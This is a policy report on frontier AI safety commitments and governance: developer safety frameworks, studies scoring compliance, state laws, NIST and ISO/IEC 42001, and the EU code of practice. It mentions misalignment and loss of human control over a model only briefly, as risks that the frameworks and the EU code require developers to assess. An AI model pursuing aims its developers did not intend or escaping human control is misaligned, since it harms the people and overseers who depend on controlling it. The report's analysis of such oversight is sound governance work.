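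Six of the original sixteen signatories were missing from METR's list ten months after the deadline: IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. When the British government announced the pledge, it had singled out Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute as evidence of the pledge's global reach.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is a good example of how these policies work. METR examined version 2 and found all nine elements it was looking for. OpenAI began rewriting the framework in August 2026. Version 2 covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. For each area, OpenAI writes a threat model, which describes how an AI system could lead to severe harm, and an internal safety group approves it. OpenAI then defines two capability thresholds, High and Critical.

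In biology, a model reaches High if it gives a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. It reaches Critical if it lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can carry out the whole process of making a dangerous agent without human intervention.

The fixed baseline matters because if OpenAI compared each model with whatever was available on the day of the test, every release by a rival would raise the baseline and make OpenAI's next model look less dangerous.

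To find out whether a model has reached a threshold, evaluators have to bring out its full abilities. A model may fail a task it can do because the tester gave it poor instructions or too little time. In seven of the twelve policies, the company says it will try to avoid underestimating its models in this way. According to METR, the frameworks of xAI, Nvidia, Cohere, Naver and Magic include no such statement, which makes a result below the threshold less reassuring for those companies' models.

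Suppose that OpenAI trains a model that can guide a biology graduate through making a known pathogen. The model has reached the High level, so OpenAI needs suitable security controls during development and cannot release the model until its safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. If a later model reaches the Critical level, OpenAI needs safeguards during development even if it has no plans to release the model, because thieves or employees could still misuse it.

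OpenAI decides what counts as a sufficient reduction. Other companies make similar judgements but define their risk levels differently. Under its framework, for instance, Microsoft rates a model "high" for these weapons if it meaningfully helps someone with a science degree produce a known threat, or an expert produce a new one. OpenAI puts helping an expert produce a new threat in its top category, so the two companies could label the same model differently.

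In the Seoul pledge, companies promised not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not control. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve policies and conditions for halting development in eight. Only six companies had both: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. Amazon, xAI and Naver had conditions only for deployment, Magic and Nvidia only for development, and Cohere had neither. So half of the published policies, as written, fell short of Seoul's central promise, regardless of whether the companies followed them.

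### Promises that changed

Anthropic soon withdrew one of those promises. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, sorted models into safety levels and tied each level to protective measures. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original policy, which required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind. Anthropic released version 3.0 on February 24, 2026, without that commitment.

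The company cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. A reasonable argument supports this position. If one careful developer stops while others continue, the others will still build dangerous models, and the developer that stopped will lose its influence over how the industry builds them. A pause by one company may therefore set it back badly without making anyone safer.

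Anthropic's promise to slow down was supposed to matter when it had competitors, since a company with no rivals hardly needs to make such a promise. If every developer agrees to stop only when the others do, each can wait for someone else to go first. A critic discussing *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong also objected that the earlier policy had read as unconditional. The critic argued that if Anthropic had meant its promise to depend on other companies, it could have written that at the start.

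In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the Centre for the Governance of AI, Williams and Freund call version 3.0 the most significant update yet to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. The revision added duties. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) covers regular risk reports, rules for choosing external reviewers and giving them access, and a roadmap of safety goals. It also contains recommendations for the whole industry and an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

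The roadmap makes some promises easier to check. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of building an internal method that would find jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders for finding weaknesses. The target date was January 1, 2027. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company finished on October 6, after comparing its automated system with bounties it had run between April and September.

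That goal had a date and a measure of success, which most of the White House commitments lacked, but Anthropic chose the goal and judged the result itself. It also involved a research project the company wanted to complete, whereas the old promise could have forced the company to stop doing something profitable.

Anthropic updated its policy four more times between April and July 2026, ending with version 3.4, according to its version history. The company publishes marked-up copies of the changes, so readers can see when it removes a promise. Under the Seoul text, companies may change their approach if they publish an update with their reasons. A signatory can therefore abandon an important safeguard and argue that it followed the agreed procedure, although this seems hard to reconcile with its promise never to develop a model whose risks it cannot control.

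OpenAI's rewrite of its safety rules followed a security breach involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, also reported that OpenAI's Astra model had neared the Critical threshold for cyberattacks, and that new monitoring added a computing overhead of about 20%, which is a substantial amount to accept for safety. But a company that rewrites its rules as a model approaches the strictest of them can just as easily loosen them as tighten them, and outsiders can find out which it did only by comparing the old and new texts.

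Other revisions have added risks. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework treats harmful manipulation and misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend) as separate risks, alongside weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. Meta's framework covers only cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks.

### Scoring the White House commitments

Wang and colleagues carried out the most detailed study of whether companies kept their promises. They broke the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording, and scored all sixteen companies on each. A company received a point if it had published enough evidence that it had done what the indicator described. The researchers used only information that the companies themselves had disclosed by December 31, 2024.

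Two researchers scored every item independently and agreed on 363 of the 480, or 75.6%. They describe this as substantial agreement, but two coin tosses would match about half the time. They attribute much of the disagreement to the vague wording of the commitments. For example, nobody has defined "advancing privacy", so it is difficult to say whether a company has done enough.

Companies scored 53.3% on average. OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points (83.3%), followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 76.7% and Microsoft with 73.3%. Amazon and Meta each scored 66.7%. Apple came last with 13.3%, though it had joined only five months before the cut-off, while the others had joined at least 15 months before.

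The companies did worst on protecting model weights. Eleven of the sixteen scored zero, and nobody scored full marks. The paper gives the average as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, but only the lower figure fits its other results. There were three indicators. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each met two, which leaves one apiece for the two remaining companies with any points. The average is therefore

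(3 × 2 + 2 × 1) / (16 × 3) = 8 / 48 ≈ 17%.

Anthropic was the only company to disclose that it has a programme for detecting insider threats. Some non-disclosure may reflect justified secrecy, but a company can disclose that it has such a programme without explaining how to evade it.

Companies also scored poorly on rewarding outsiders who report faults, averaging 34.4%, and eight scored zero. Secrecy is a weaker excuse here, because companies need to publicize a bounty to attract many reports.

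The best result, 92.2% for identifying AI-generated audio and images, is inflated because many companies made no audio or image models and got full marks because they had nothing to label. Those marks were worth four points out of 30, as many as Apple earned in total. Among the eight companies that did make such models, the average was 83.9%, still the highest for any commitment. Several of them followed an existing industry standard for recording where content came from, whereas there was no agreed method for "empowering" a safety team.

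The scoring was generous in other places. Meta received the point for protecting children because of its partnerships with two child-protection organisations, even though its message encryption hides child sexual exploitation from detection. Every company got a point for belonging to an information-sharing forum because all had joined a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing information with the government itself.

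Members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74.4%, while the ten other companies averaged 40.7%. The gap doesn't show that joining the Forum made companies more careful, because the Forum admits developers that already publish safety guidelines, and its members include some of the richest companies in the world. Membership also earned points, because the researchers counted the Forum as a channel for sharing information about risks. Some of the commitments also made little sense for the other companies. For example, a business that mostly builds on other developers' models has fewer weights of its own to protect.

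### What public documents cannot reveal

A company can score zero in this study because it broke a promise or because it kept it without saying so publicly. Only one of the eight commitments required public reporting, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that companies may have done more than they disclosed. The study could also overstate compliance, since a company would earn the point for publishing an impressive account of its safety team even if it overruled that team whenever a release was at stake.

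Scores also cannot show whether a promise changed what a company did. OpenAI and Anthropic might have red-teamed their models even without making commitments to the White House. To find out, researchers would need to know what each company was doing before it signed. Wang and colleagues recommend that future signatories publish a report six months after making a commitment, listing what they did to meet it.

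Some broken pledges come to light without detailed scoring because the recipient knows whether it received what was promised. At the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England, four developers agreed to give governments access to models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites an April 2024 Politico report that three of the four had not yet given the UK's AI Safety Institute this access.

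The Seoul promises are harder to check in this way, because most of them concern decisions inside the company. METR's comparison is a year newer than the evidence in the White House study, but it records whether a company's framework contains a given element, not whether the company acts on it. An outsider would need test results, internal messages and records of who approved a release to know whether a company had kept to its own threshold.

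### When a broken promise has legal consequences

California's SB 53, which has applied since January 1, 2026, turns part of a company's framework into a legal duty. A large frontier developer must write, publish, implement and comply with a framework that describes its thresholds for catastrophic risk and how it uses outside standards and industry best practice. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including materially false statements about whether the company is following its framework.

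A developer could satisfy the requirement on standards by describing how it considers them, even if it adopts few. The duty to comply with its own framework is stronger. If a company publishes a commitment to test, before release, whether each new model can help with biological weapons, and then skips the test to meet a launch date, it violates both the commitment and the law.

Under SB 53, developers still write their own frameworks and can change them, though they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days of a material change. A developer can therefore raise a threshold that it would be penalized for ignoring. A careful developer that makes precise promises may even take on more legal risk than a rival with a vague framework.

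Developers can also keep their most ambitious promises out of the framework they publish to comply with the law. Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for SB 53 in December 2025 and still describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. The company dropped the pause commitment from the voluntary policy eight weeks after the law took effect.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, closely follows the California law after amendments she negotiated with legislators. It takes effect on January 1, 2027. Like the California law, it requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, but they must report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act also creates an office within the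 state's financial regulator to oversee developers, which should give New York more staff who can evaluate the frameworks.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, offers another way to enforce these pledges. It doesn't need a law about AI, because federal law already prohibits companies from deceiving consumers. A statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable customer about something that would affect their decision. The FTC has long applied this rule to privacy promises. Facebook settled one such case in 2012, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion over charges that it had broken that settlement.

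A safety pledge could lead to a similar case if a developer told customers that outside experts tested all its models and then sold one that no outsider had seen. The FTC would find it much harder to act on a promise to "advance AI safety research", since almost any research would fulfil it. Vague wording therefore protects a company from regulators as well as from academic scorers. It would also be difficult to call a change of policy deceptive if the company announced it openly.

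The FTC opened inquiries into AI companies in 2026. It can compel companies to hand over internal documents and their staff to testify, so it can examine the evidence that Wang and colleagues could not see. However, its job is to establish whether a company misled consumers, so it may not act against a developer that is honest about having weak safeguards.

Legislators have begun to propose rules that depend less on companies' voluntary pledges. According to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), California unveiled plans in November 2026 for emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside AI laboratories. An independent monitor could see whether a company had skipped a test before the model went on sale, without waiting for the company to publish anything. In Congress, Representative Lori Trahan released a revised FRONTIER Act that would set a federal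 floor for AI legislation and add self-improving AI systems as a category of catastrophic risk. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) predicts that California's choices in carrying out SB 53 will influence AI governance well beyond the state.

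## The NIST risk framework and ISO/IEC 42001 certification

SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they use national and international standards. The obvious US candidate is the AI Risk Management Framework, which NIST published in January 2023. The main international standard is ISO/IEC 42001, published that December. Organisations can be certified to ISO/IEC 42001 but not to NIST's framework. Both apply to almost any organisation that builds or uses AI, from frontier developers to small businesses that use a chatbot. They describe how an organisation should manage risk but don't limit how dangerous a model may be.

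### How NIST's framework works

Congress called for the NIST framework in a 2020 law. According to *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), NIST requested information, held three workshops and took public comments on a concept paper and two drafts. NIST says more than 240 organisations from industry, universities, civil society and government contributed over 18 months.

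The framework divides the work into four functions (govern, map, measure and manage), which NIST splits into 19 categories and 72 more specific outcomes. A hospital that wants an AI system to sort patients' messages by urgency might use them like this:

- Govern: the hospital adds the system to its inventory, makes an executive responsible for it, trains the staff and plans for a failure at the supplier.
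- Map: it writes down who will use the system, what happens to a patient whose urgent message lands in the routine pile, and how a nurse will oversee the sorting. It can then make a first decision on whether to go ahead.
- Measure: it tests the system under realistic conditions, starting with the most serious risks, and records any risk it cannot measure. Independent assessors, or staff who did not build the system, take part.
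- Manage: it decides whether to proceed, gives someone the means to switch the system off, tells users about the remaining risks and reports errors to the people they affect.

NIST says these outcomes are not a checklist. Users may choose which categories to apply and work through them in almost any order. Two companies can therefore both say they follow the framework even if their practices have little in common. Because NIST doesn't certify anyone, it is also hard to tell how many companies actually follow it.

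For frontier AI, the NIST framework's biggest omission is a limit on acceptable risk. The framework defines risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how bad its consequences would be, but it "does not prescribe risk tolerance", meaning how much risk an organisation is ready to bear. Where no law or professional rule sets the tolerance, the organisation sets its own. One outcome under the framework's "measure" function is a demonstration that the system is safe and that its remaining risk falls within that tolerance.

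If two developers' models both raise novices' success rate in a simulated biological attack from 10% to 20%, one developer could release its model and the other could hold its model back, even though both followed NIST's advice in full.

Under the NIST framework, if a system presents unacceptable risks, including catastrophic ones, development and deployment "should cease in a safe manner" until the organisation can manage them sufficiently. The developer decides which risks are unacceptable and when they are sufficiently managed, as with the similar promise that companies made in Seoul.

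NIST also warns that using the framework will not by itself give an organisation the right incentives, and it left to later evaluation whether the framework makes AI systems more trustworthy. That work is still at an early stage. *The Evolving AI Landscape & NIST's AI Initiatives* (Schlenoff, 2026), a presentation by the head of the agency's AI standards division, lists a report on how one might evaluate the impact of AI standards.

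### Profiles and revisions

NIST publishes profiles that adapt the framework to particular settings. The generative AI profile, which NIST released in July 2024, is the most relevant to frontier AI. It covers twelve risks, including confident false statements and help with chemical or biological weapons, and suggests just over 200 actions. A Texas law passed in 2025 gives a company a defence if it discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with the profile.

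NIST's newer documents cover narrower subjects. A draft profile on cybersecurity covers the protection of AI systems, the use of AI in defence, and attacks that use AI. It is voluntary, but KPMG (2026) notes that regulators may come to treat it as a benchmark for diligence. In April 2026 NIST proposed a profile for operators of critical infrastructure. In August it published a draft method for building AI evaluations, which ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes as a four-stage alternative to one-size-fits-all tests. Tailored tests suit a hospital concerned with its own patients' messages, but they are less useful to the public because results are hard to compare when each developer designs its own tests.

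The framework is still at version 1.0. In July 2025, the White House's AI Action Plan instructed NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. The revision was still in progress in August 2026. It will probably change the framework's core, since one of the 19 categories covers workforce diversity. By the end of September 2026, NIST had retitled its AI topic page *Super intelligence*, and its cybersecurity centre now calls the draft cybersecurity profile the *Cyber SI Profile*.

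These edits matter for trust because they were made to a text that a company or court might rely on, and the White House can order an agency to rewrite it. They don't make any frontier model more or less dangerous.

The harder problem is that the technology has changed since 2023. According to Schlenoff's slides, governance approaches designed for predictive AI, which classifies and forecasts, are "brittle" when applied to agents that plan and act for themselves, and no consensus standards for agents existed yet.

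### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

ISO/IEC 42001 is a management-system standard, which means that it sets requirements for how an organisation runs itself, as ISO 9001 does for quality and ISO/IEC 27001 does for information security. These are process standards, which differ from outcome standards, or what OMB would call performance standards. For example, ISO 9001 requires a life jacket manufacturer to find out what its customers need and to follow its written procedures, whereas an outcome standard would state how long the jacket must keep an adult afloat.

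The main requirements are in clauses 4 to 10, as Schellman's *The ISO/IEC 42001 Certification Requirements Explained* (2024) sets out. Each clause covers one part of the management system:

- context: what the organisation does with AI, who has an interest in it, and where the management system begins and ends
- leadership: a policy from senior managers and clear responsibilities
- planning: assessing risks, and the effects that AI systems could have on people
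- support: staff, training and documents
- operation: carrying out the plans
- performance evaluation: monitoring, internal audits and reviews by management
- improvement: correcting failures and their causes

An annex adds 38 controls under nine objectives, according to Nexurion's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023*. 365agents' *ISO/IEC 42001*, which the company wrote for customers of its AI voice agents, lists areas such as training data, system life cycles, and supplier relations. A company doesn't have to adopt all 38 controls. It writes a Statement of Applicability that names the controls it considers relevant and explains why it left out the rest. One control requires a company to define and document how it tests its AI systems and by what criteria, but the company chooses the criteria. Google Cloud's *ISO/IEC 42001* page for customers states that the standard "does not mandate specific AI controls".

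### How certification proceeds

A company first chooses the scope of its management system, meaning the products and activities it covers. It then hires a certification body, which audits the company in two stages. Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process* explains that auditors review the system's documents and design in stage 1, and check in stage 2 whether it works in practice.

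Stage 1 usually takes a day or two and stage 2 one to three weeks, according to the same organisation's *ISO 42001 Lessons Learned from Auditing and Implementing the Framework*. During stage 2 the auditors interview staff, watch processes and collect evidence. If they find that the company falls short of a requirement, it has to deal with the problem before it gets the certificate.

The certificate lasts three years, with a shorter surveillance audit each year. A-LIGN's *Certificate of Registration* (2025) for the software company Automation Anywhere, for example, runs from October 21, 2025 to October 21, 2028, and cites version 1.2 of the company's Statement of Applicability. A customer needs both the certificate's scope and that statement to tell what the auditors looked at. Annual audits are also slow for frontier AI, since a developer can release several models between audits.

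Because anyone can issue a certificate, national accreditation bodies assess the certifiers. BSI (2026), a British certifier, announced in March 2026 that it had accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 from three such bodies, in the United States, the United Kingdom and the Netherlands. Since July 2025, accreditors have had a dedicated standard, ISO/IEC 42006, which sets requirements for organisations that certify AI management systems, including the competence of their auditors and their independence from clients.

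India's accreditation board, NABCB, checks certifiers against these rules clause by clause, using its *Checklist for Document Review Report for AIMS 42006* (2026). Under one clause, a certifier may lecture at public courses on AI management if it gives only generic, publicly available information, but this exemption does not cover in-house training for a client. A certifier may also review a client before the audit, but only to settle the scope and find out whether the client is ready.

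These rules are meant to keep certifiers from auditing their own advice. They don't change the usual commercial arrangement, in which the company chooses and pays the certifier.

### What the certificates of frontier developers cover

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, announced its ISO/IEC 42001 certification in November 2024 and named four services: Bedrock, which gives customers access to models from several developers; Q Business, which answers employees' questions from company data; Textract, which reads scanned documents; and Transcribe, which turns speech into text. A year later AWS passed its first surveillance audit with no findings. Bedrock had added new models in the meantime, but the auditors were certifying how Amazon managed the service.

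In its *ISO 42001 FAQs*, AWS makes the modest and accurate claim to customers that an independent third party has validated that the company is "taking proactive steps to manage risks and opportunities".

Anthropic (2025) made a larger claim for its own ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, which it announced in January 2025. It called the certificate independent validation of "a comprehensive framework to identify, assess and mitigate potential risks", including rigorous testing to verify that systems behave as intended. It hoped the certification would assure the public of its commitment to AI safety. Schellman, which also certified Amazon, did the audit under accreditation from the American accreditation board, ANAB.

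The scope of Anthropic's certificate is harder to find. The announcement refers only to "our AI management system" and directs readers to the company's Trust Center for the certificate. Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025), a public record of the certification, does not state the scope either. An Anthropic help page lists the certificate in an article about commercial products such as Claude for Work and the API, and directs users of the consumer plans to a separate article. Members of the public whom the announcement was meant to reassure therefore have to look up the certificate to learn whether it covers the product on their phone.

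Anthropic still listed its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in July 2026, five months after it dropped the pause commitment from its Responsible Scaling Policy. This is consistent with the standard, which requires a company to plan changes to its management system, because those changes can include removing a safeguard.

Google's certificate covers Google Cloud Platform, Workspace and the Gemini app. Microsoft has independent auditors examine Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat. At least four of the Frontier Model Forum's six members therefore hold a certificate, but Amazon, Google and Microsoft describe the scope of theirs as products that customers use, without mentioning models that exist only inside the company.

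An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate attests that, at the time of the audit, the company had a managed process for AI risks within the stated scope and was following it. It is not evidence that a particular model is safe. An auditor could confirm that a company tests its models for help with biological weapons, records the results and sends them to a named executive, without knowing whether the tests are any good. Judging a model's safety requires testing the model itself, as CAISI does.

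### Whether certification changes conduct

Management standards can spread widely. ISO counted more than 1.2 million ISO 9001 certificates at the end of 2022, and large buyers often ask their suppliers for one. ISO/IEC 42001 is at a much earlier stage of adoption. BSI, which itself sells AI certification, reports rapidly growing demand for it. A certificate can help small suppliers answer security questionnaires. 365agents, for example, offers its paperwork to customers who send them.

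ISO/IEC 42001 is too new for long-term studies of its effects, so the best evidence comes from older management standards. *Covenants with Weak Swords* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) examined more than 3,000 American facilities regulated as major sources of air pollution. Facilities certified under ISO 14001, the environmental management standard, cut their emissions more than uncertified ones. The difference remained after controlling for each facility's earlier emissions and record of legal compliance.

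This is encouraging, because ISO 14001 doesn't set emission limits either. But these facilities already had legal limits on their emissions, and the government collected data on them, so a manager who set up a better system knew what it was supposed to achieve. Frontier developers have no comparable limit and no agreed measure of how much danger they create.

Evidence from ISO 9001, the quality management standard, suggests that companies improve mainly in the areas a standard focuses on. Levine and Toffel (2010), in *Quality Management and Job Quality*, compared adopters with similar non-adopters in a sample of nearly 1,000 Californian firms. The adopters were more likely to survive, and their sales and payrolls grew faster. Their injury rates fell slightly, but their total injury costs did not. Workplace safety is not the main subject of ISO 9001. ISO/IEC 42001 does deal with harm to people,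 but among many other things, so a developer could greatly improve its documentation and data management without getting better at detecting a dangerous capability.

Companies also differ widely from the average. In *Decoupling of Standard Implementation from Certification* (2011), Aravind and Christmann found that some facilities with ISO 14001 certificates had implemented the standard much more thoroughly than others and had better environmental results. Customers could not have told these facilities apart, because all of them held the same certificate.

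Part of the explanation may be who pays the auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested this in Gujarat, India, in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013). Industrial plants there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and these auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a random group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central pool and had others repeat some of the measurements. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants reduced their pollution. The study covered measurements of smoke and waste water rather than audits of management, but ISO/IEC 42006 leaves the same incentive in place.

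### Box-ticking, or a basis for stronger rules

Critics call process standards box-ticking, and the criticism has force here because the company chooses the scope, the controls, the risk tolerance and the certifier. It can keep excellent records, pass every audit and still release a dangerous model.

Much of industry likes this freedom. Schlenoff's slides quote favorable comments on NIST, including one from Schneider Electric, an electrical equipment maker, that welcomed "allowing developers and deployers of AI to self-assess risk". Self-assessment is reasonable for a company using AI to predict when a transformer will fail, because the company knows the equipment better than any regulator and will bear much of the loss from a mistake. It is less reasonable for a frontier developer, because most of the people a cyberattack could hurt are not its customers.

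Defenders reply that stronger rules depend on procedures that an outsider can audit. An examiner who wants to know whether a developer skipped a test needs to see which tests it had planned, what the results were and who approved the release. If the company never kept those records, regulators can punish it under the law but cannot recover them. Bank supervision already works this way. The OCC (2026), which regulates national banks in the United States, has issued a framework for examiners assessing banks' use of AI that covers documentation, testing, internal audit, independent challenge and the risks from suppliers. A bank that has to satisfy those examiners has good reason to demand the same records from the developer whose model it uses.

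*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal for federal oversight, makes a similar argument. It says that developers now write their own standards with almost no supervision, and that without common standards regulators can't set requirements and examiners can't enforce them. But the standards it proposes are very different from ISO/IEC 42001. Federal agencies would define hazard levels for AI models and the safeguards each level requires, much as the government already does for nuclear facilities and biological laboratories. A developer with a good management system would have many of the records examiners would ask for, but it would also have to accept limits set by those agencies.

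## The European Union's code of practice and harmonised standards

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce serious risks, but it leaves most of the detail to voluntary documents. The Act does not specify which tests developers should run or how much risk is too much. A developer can settle those questions by following a code of practice or, once one exists, a harmonised standard. It can also use its own method if it can persuade the European Commission, the EU's executive, that the method is adequate.

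### What the AI Act requires

The Act's rules on general-purpose AI cover models that can perform a wide range of tasks and that other businesses can build into their products. Article 53 applies to every provider, meaning a company that develops such a model and puts it on the EU market. The provider must keep technical documentation, tell businesses that build on the model what its abilities and limits are, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of its training data.

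Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", which could do large-scale harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The provider must:

- evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses
- assess and mitigate the systemic risks
- record serious incidents and report them to the authorities
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on against theft and intrusion

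As adopted, the Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. That is a tenth of California's threshold and the figure Anthropic now recommends.

These duties took effect on August 2, 2025. The Commission can enforce them only from 2026 for new models and from 2027 for models already on the market, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025).

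### How a voluntary document gains legal effect

A harmonised standard is a European standard that the Commission has requested and then cited in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities must presume that a company following it complies with the legal requirements the standard covers, which is known as a presumption of conformity. For example, if an inspector thinks a company's testing records are too thin, but the company kept them as the standard prescribes, the inspector has to show that the standard itself falls short of the law. A company that kept its records by its own method would have to defend that method to the inspector.

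Companies can ignore the standard, but the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn* argues that this would be impractical for most firms.

European courts treat harmonised standards as more than private documents. In 2016, the EU's Court of Justice held in James Elliott Construction, a dispute over building materials, that a harmonised standard forms part of EU law. In 2024, it ruled that the public interest required the Commission to disclose such standards, which standards bodies normally sell.

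No harmonised standard exists yet for general-purpose models. In the meantime, Articles 53 and 55 of the AI Act allow providers to rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance. According to *AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament research service briefing updated in October 2026, the Commission presents the code as comparable to harmonised standards, but only the standards confer a presumption of conformity.

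| Route to compliance | Who writes it | Legal benefit | Available for frontier models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmonised standard | Committees of the European standards bodies, at the Commission's request | Presumption of conformity | No; the Commission had not requested one by October 2026 |
| Code of practice | Independent experts whom the Commission appointed | A recognised way to demonstrate compliance | Yes, since August 2025 |
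| Company's own method | The company | None; the company must show that the method is adequate | Yes |

Signing the code still has advantages. The European Commission promises that signatories will have less administrative work and more legal certainty than companies that prove compliance in other ways. When the Commission sets a fine, it must also take into account any commitments the company made under the code.

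### How the code came about

The EU published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice on July 10, 2025. Thirteen independent experts drafted it, according to the World Internet Conference (2025). They chaired four working groups, and Yoshua Bengio led the one on technical ways to reduce risk. *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Hill, 2025) reports that nearly 1,000 participants took part in the process. They included AI companies, academics and civil society groups.

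The work began with a plenary meeting in September 2024. The chairs published drafts in November, December and March, and took comments after each. They missed the target date of May 2025 by about two months. On August 1, the day before the duties took effect, the Commission and the member states' AI Board confirmed that the code was adequate.

The code changed substantially between drafts. For example, the first draft included large-scale discrimination among the systemic risks that every signatory would have to assess, but the third moved it to a list of further risks to consider.

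Critics blamed such changes on lobbying. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence in Brussels, investigated the drafting with the German group LobbyControl. They concluded that large technology companies had enjoyed "structural advantages" from early on, according to Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants*. Model developers, for instance, had dedicated workshops with the chairs. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, presented the companies' involvement as a merit. She called the code "co-designed by AI stakeholders" and aligned with their needs, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

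The companies had no vote on the text of the kind they would have on the board of the Frontier Model Forum, but they could refuse to sign it. A voluntary code that no major developer signed would have been a failure for the Commission, so the drafters had good reason to avoid requirements that the companies would find intolerable.

### What the Safety and Security chapter requires

The code has three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters correspond to Article 53 and concern all providers of general-purpose models. The Safety and Security chapter corresponds to Article 55, so it concerns only providers of models with systemic risk. Its ten commitments describe how a developer should handle a model from early development until after release.

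The developer first writes a safety framework like those that companies promised in Seoul. This framework must also name the points in development that trigger a new evaluation and estimate when the developer's models will reach the next level of risk. The developer sends the full text to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, and reviews the framework at least once a year.

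For each model, the developer then identifies the systemic risks. It always has to assess four of them:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of human control over the model
- help with cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people on a large scale

Under the code, a company must analyse each risk using model evaluations, scenarios of how the harm could occur, and estimates of its likelihood and severity. Evaluators must try to bring out the model's full abilities, a requirement that some companies' own frameworks lack.

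Independent external evaluators must also assess the model, which the Seoul pledge did not require. A company is exempt if it can show either that the model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or that it searched for qualified evaluators and found none. Few organisations can do this work, so the second exemption may apply quite often.

Next the developer decides whether the risk is acceptable. It defines its own measurable risk tiers, including at least one that its models have not reached, and leaves a margin for error. If the risk is unacceptable, the developer must not go ahead until it has reduced the risk, and it may have to restrict or withdraw a model already on sale. The code is stricter than NIST's framework about how a developer must justify its risk tolerance, but about as permissive about how much risk it may tolerate.

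The developer also has to protect unreleased model weights against outside hackers and insiders. It then reports on the model to the AI Office, normally by the day of release. In the report, the developer explains why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and includes the evaluation results. For its most capable models, it has to update the report at least every six months.

Another commitment covers who within the company is responsible for managing risk. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), it distinguishes four responsibilities: overseeing risk (perhaps a board committee), owning it (perhaps the executive in charge of a model), supporting and monitoring the risk owners (perhaps a chief risk officer), and providing assurance that the controls work (perhaps internal auditors). People with these responsibilities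 must have enough staff, money, information and computing power. The report, published fifteen months after the code, includes a detailed checklist because the commitment's wording needed clarification.

Finally, the code sets deadlines for a first report on a serious incident, counted from when the company learns that its model was involved:

- two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure
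- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights
- ten days for a death
- fifteen days for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment

Most of this information goes only to the AI Office. Companies must publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only where that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they may leave out sensitive details. The code therefore gives the AI Office much better grounds for judging a developer than it had before, but everyone else has to rely on the AI Office's judgment.

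### Who signed

*General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an encyclopedia article, lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral and the German developer Aleph Alpha as signatories of the code. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. As of January 2026, Meta was the most prominent company to have refused, and Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek had not signed either.

Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the AI Act. xAI said it supported AI safety, but that other parts of the Act and the code would harm innovation and that the copyright provisions overreached. Google signed despite similar worries about copyright, trade secrets and delays.

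Meta's objection has some basis, since the Act does not mention many of the code's details, such as risk tiers and six-monthly updates. But a code that only repeated the Act would be useless, because companies would still not know what counts as an adequate evaluation. Signing would also have required Meta to assess loss of control and harmful manipulation, which its own framework does not cover.

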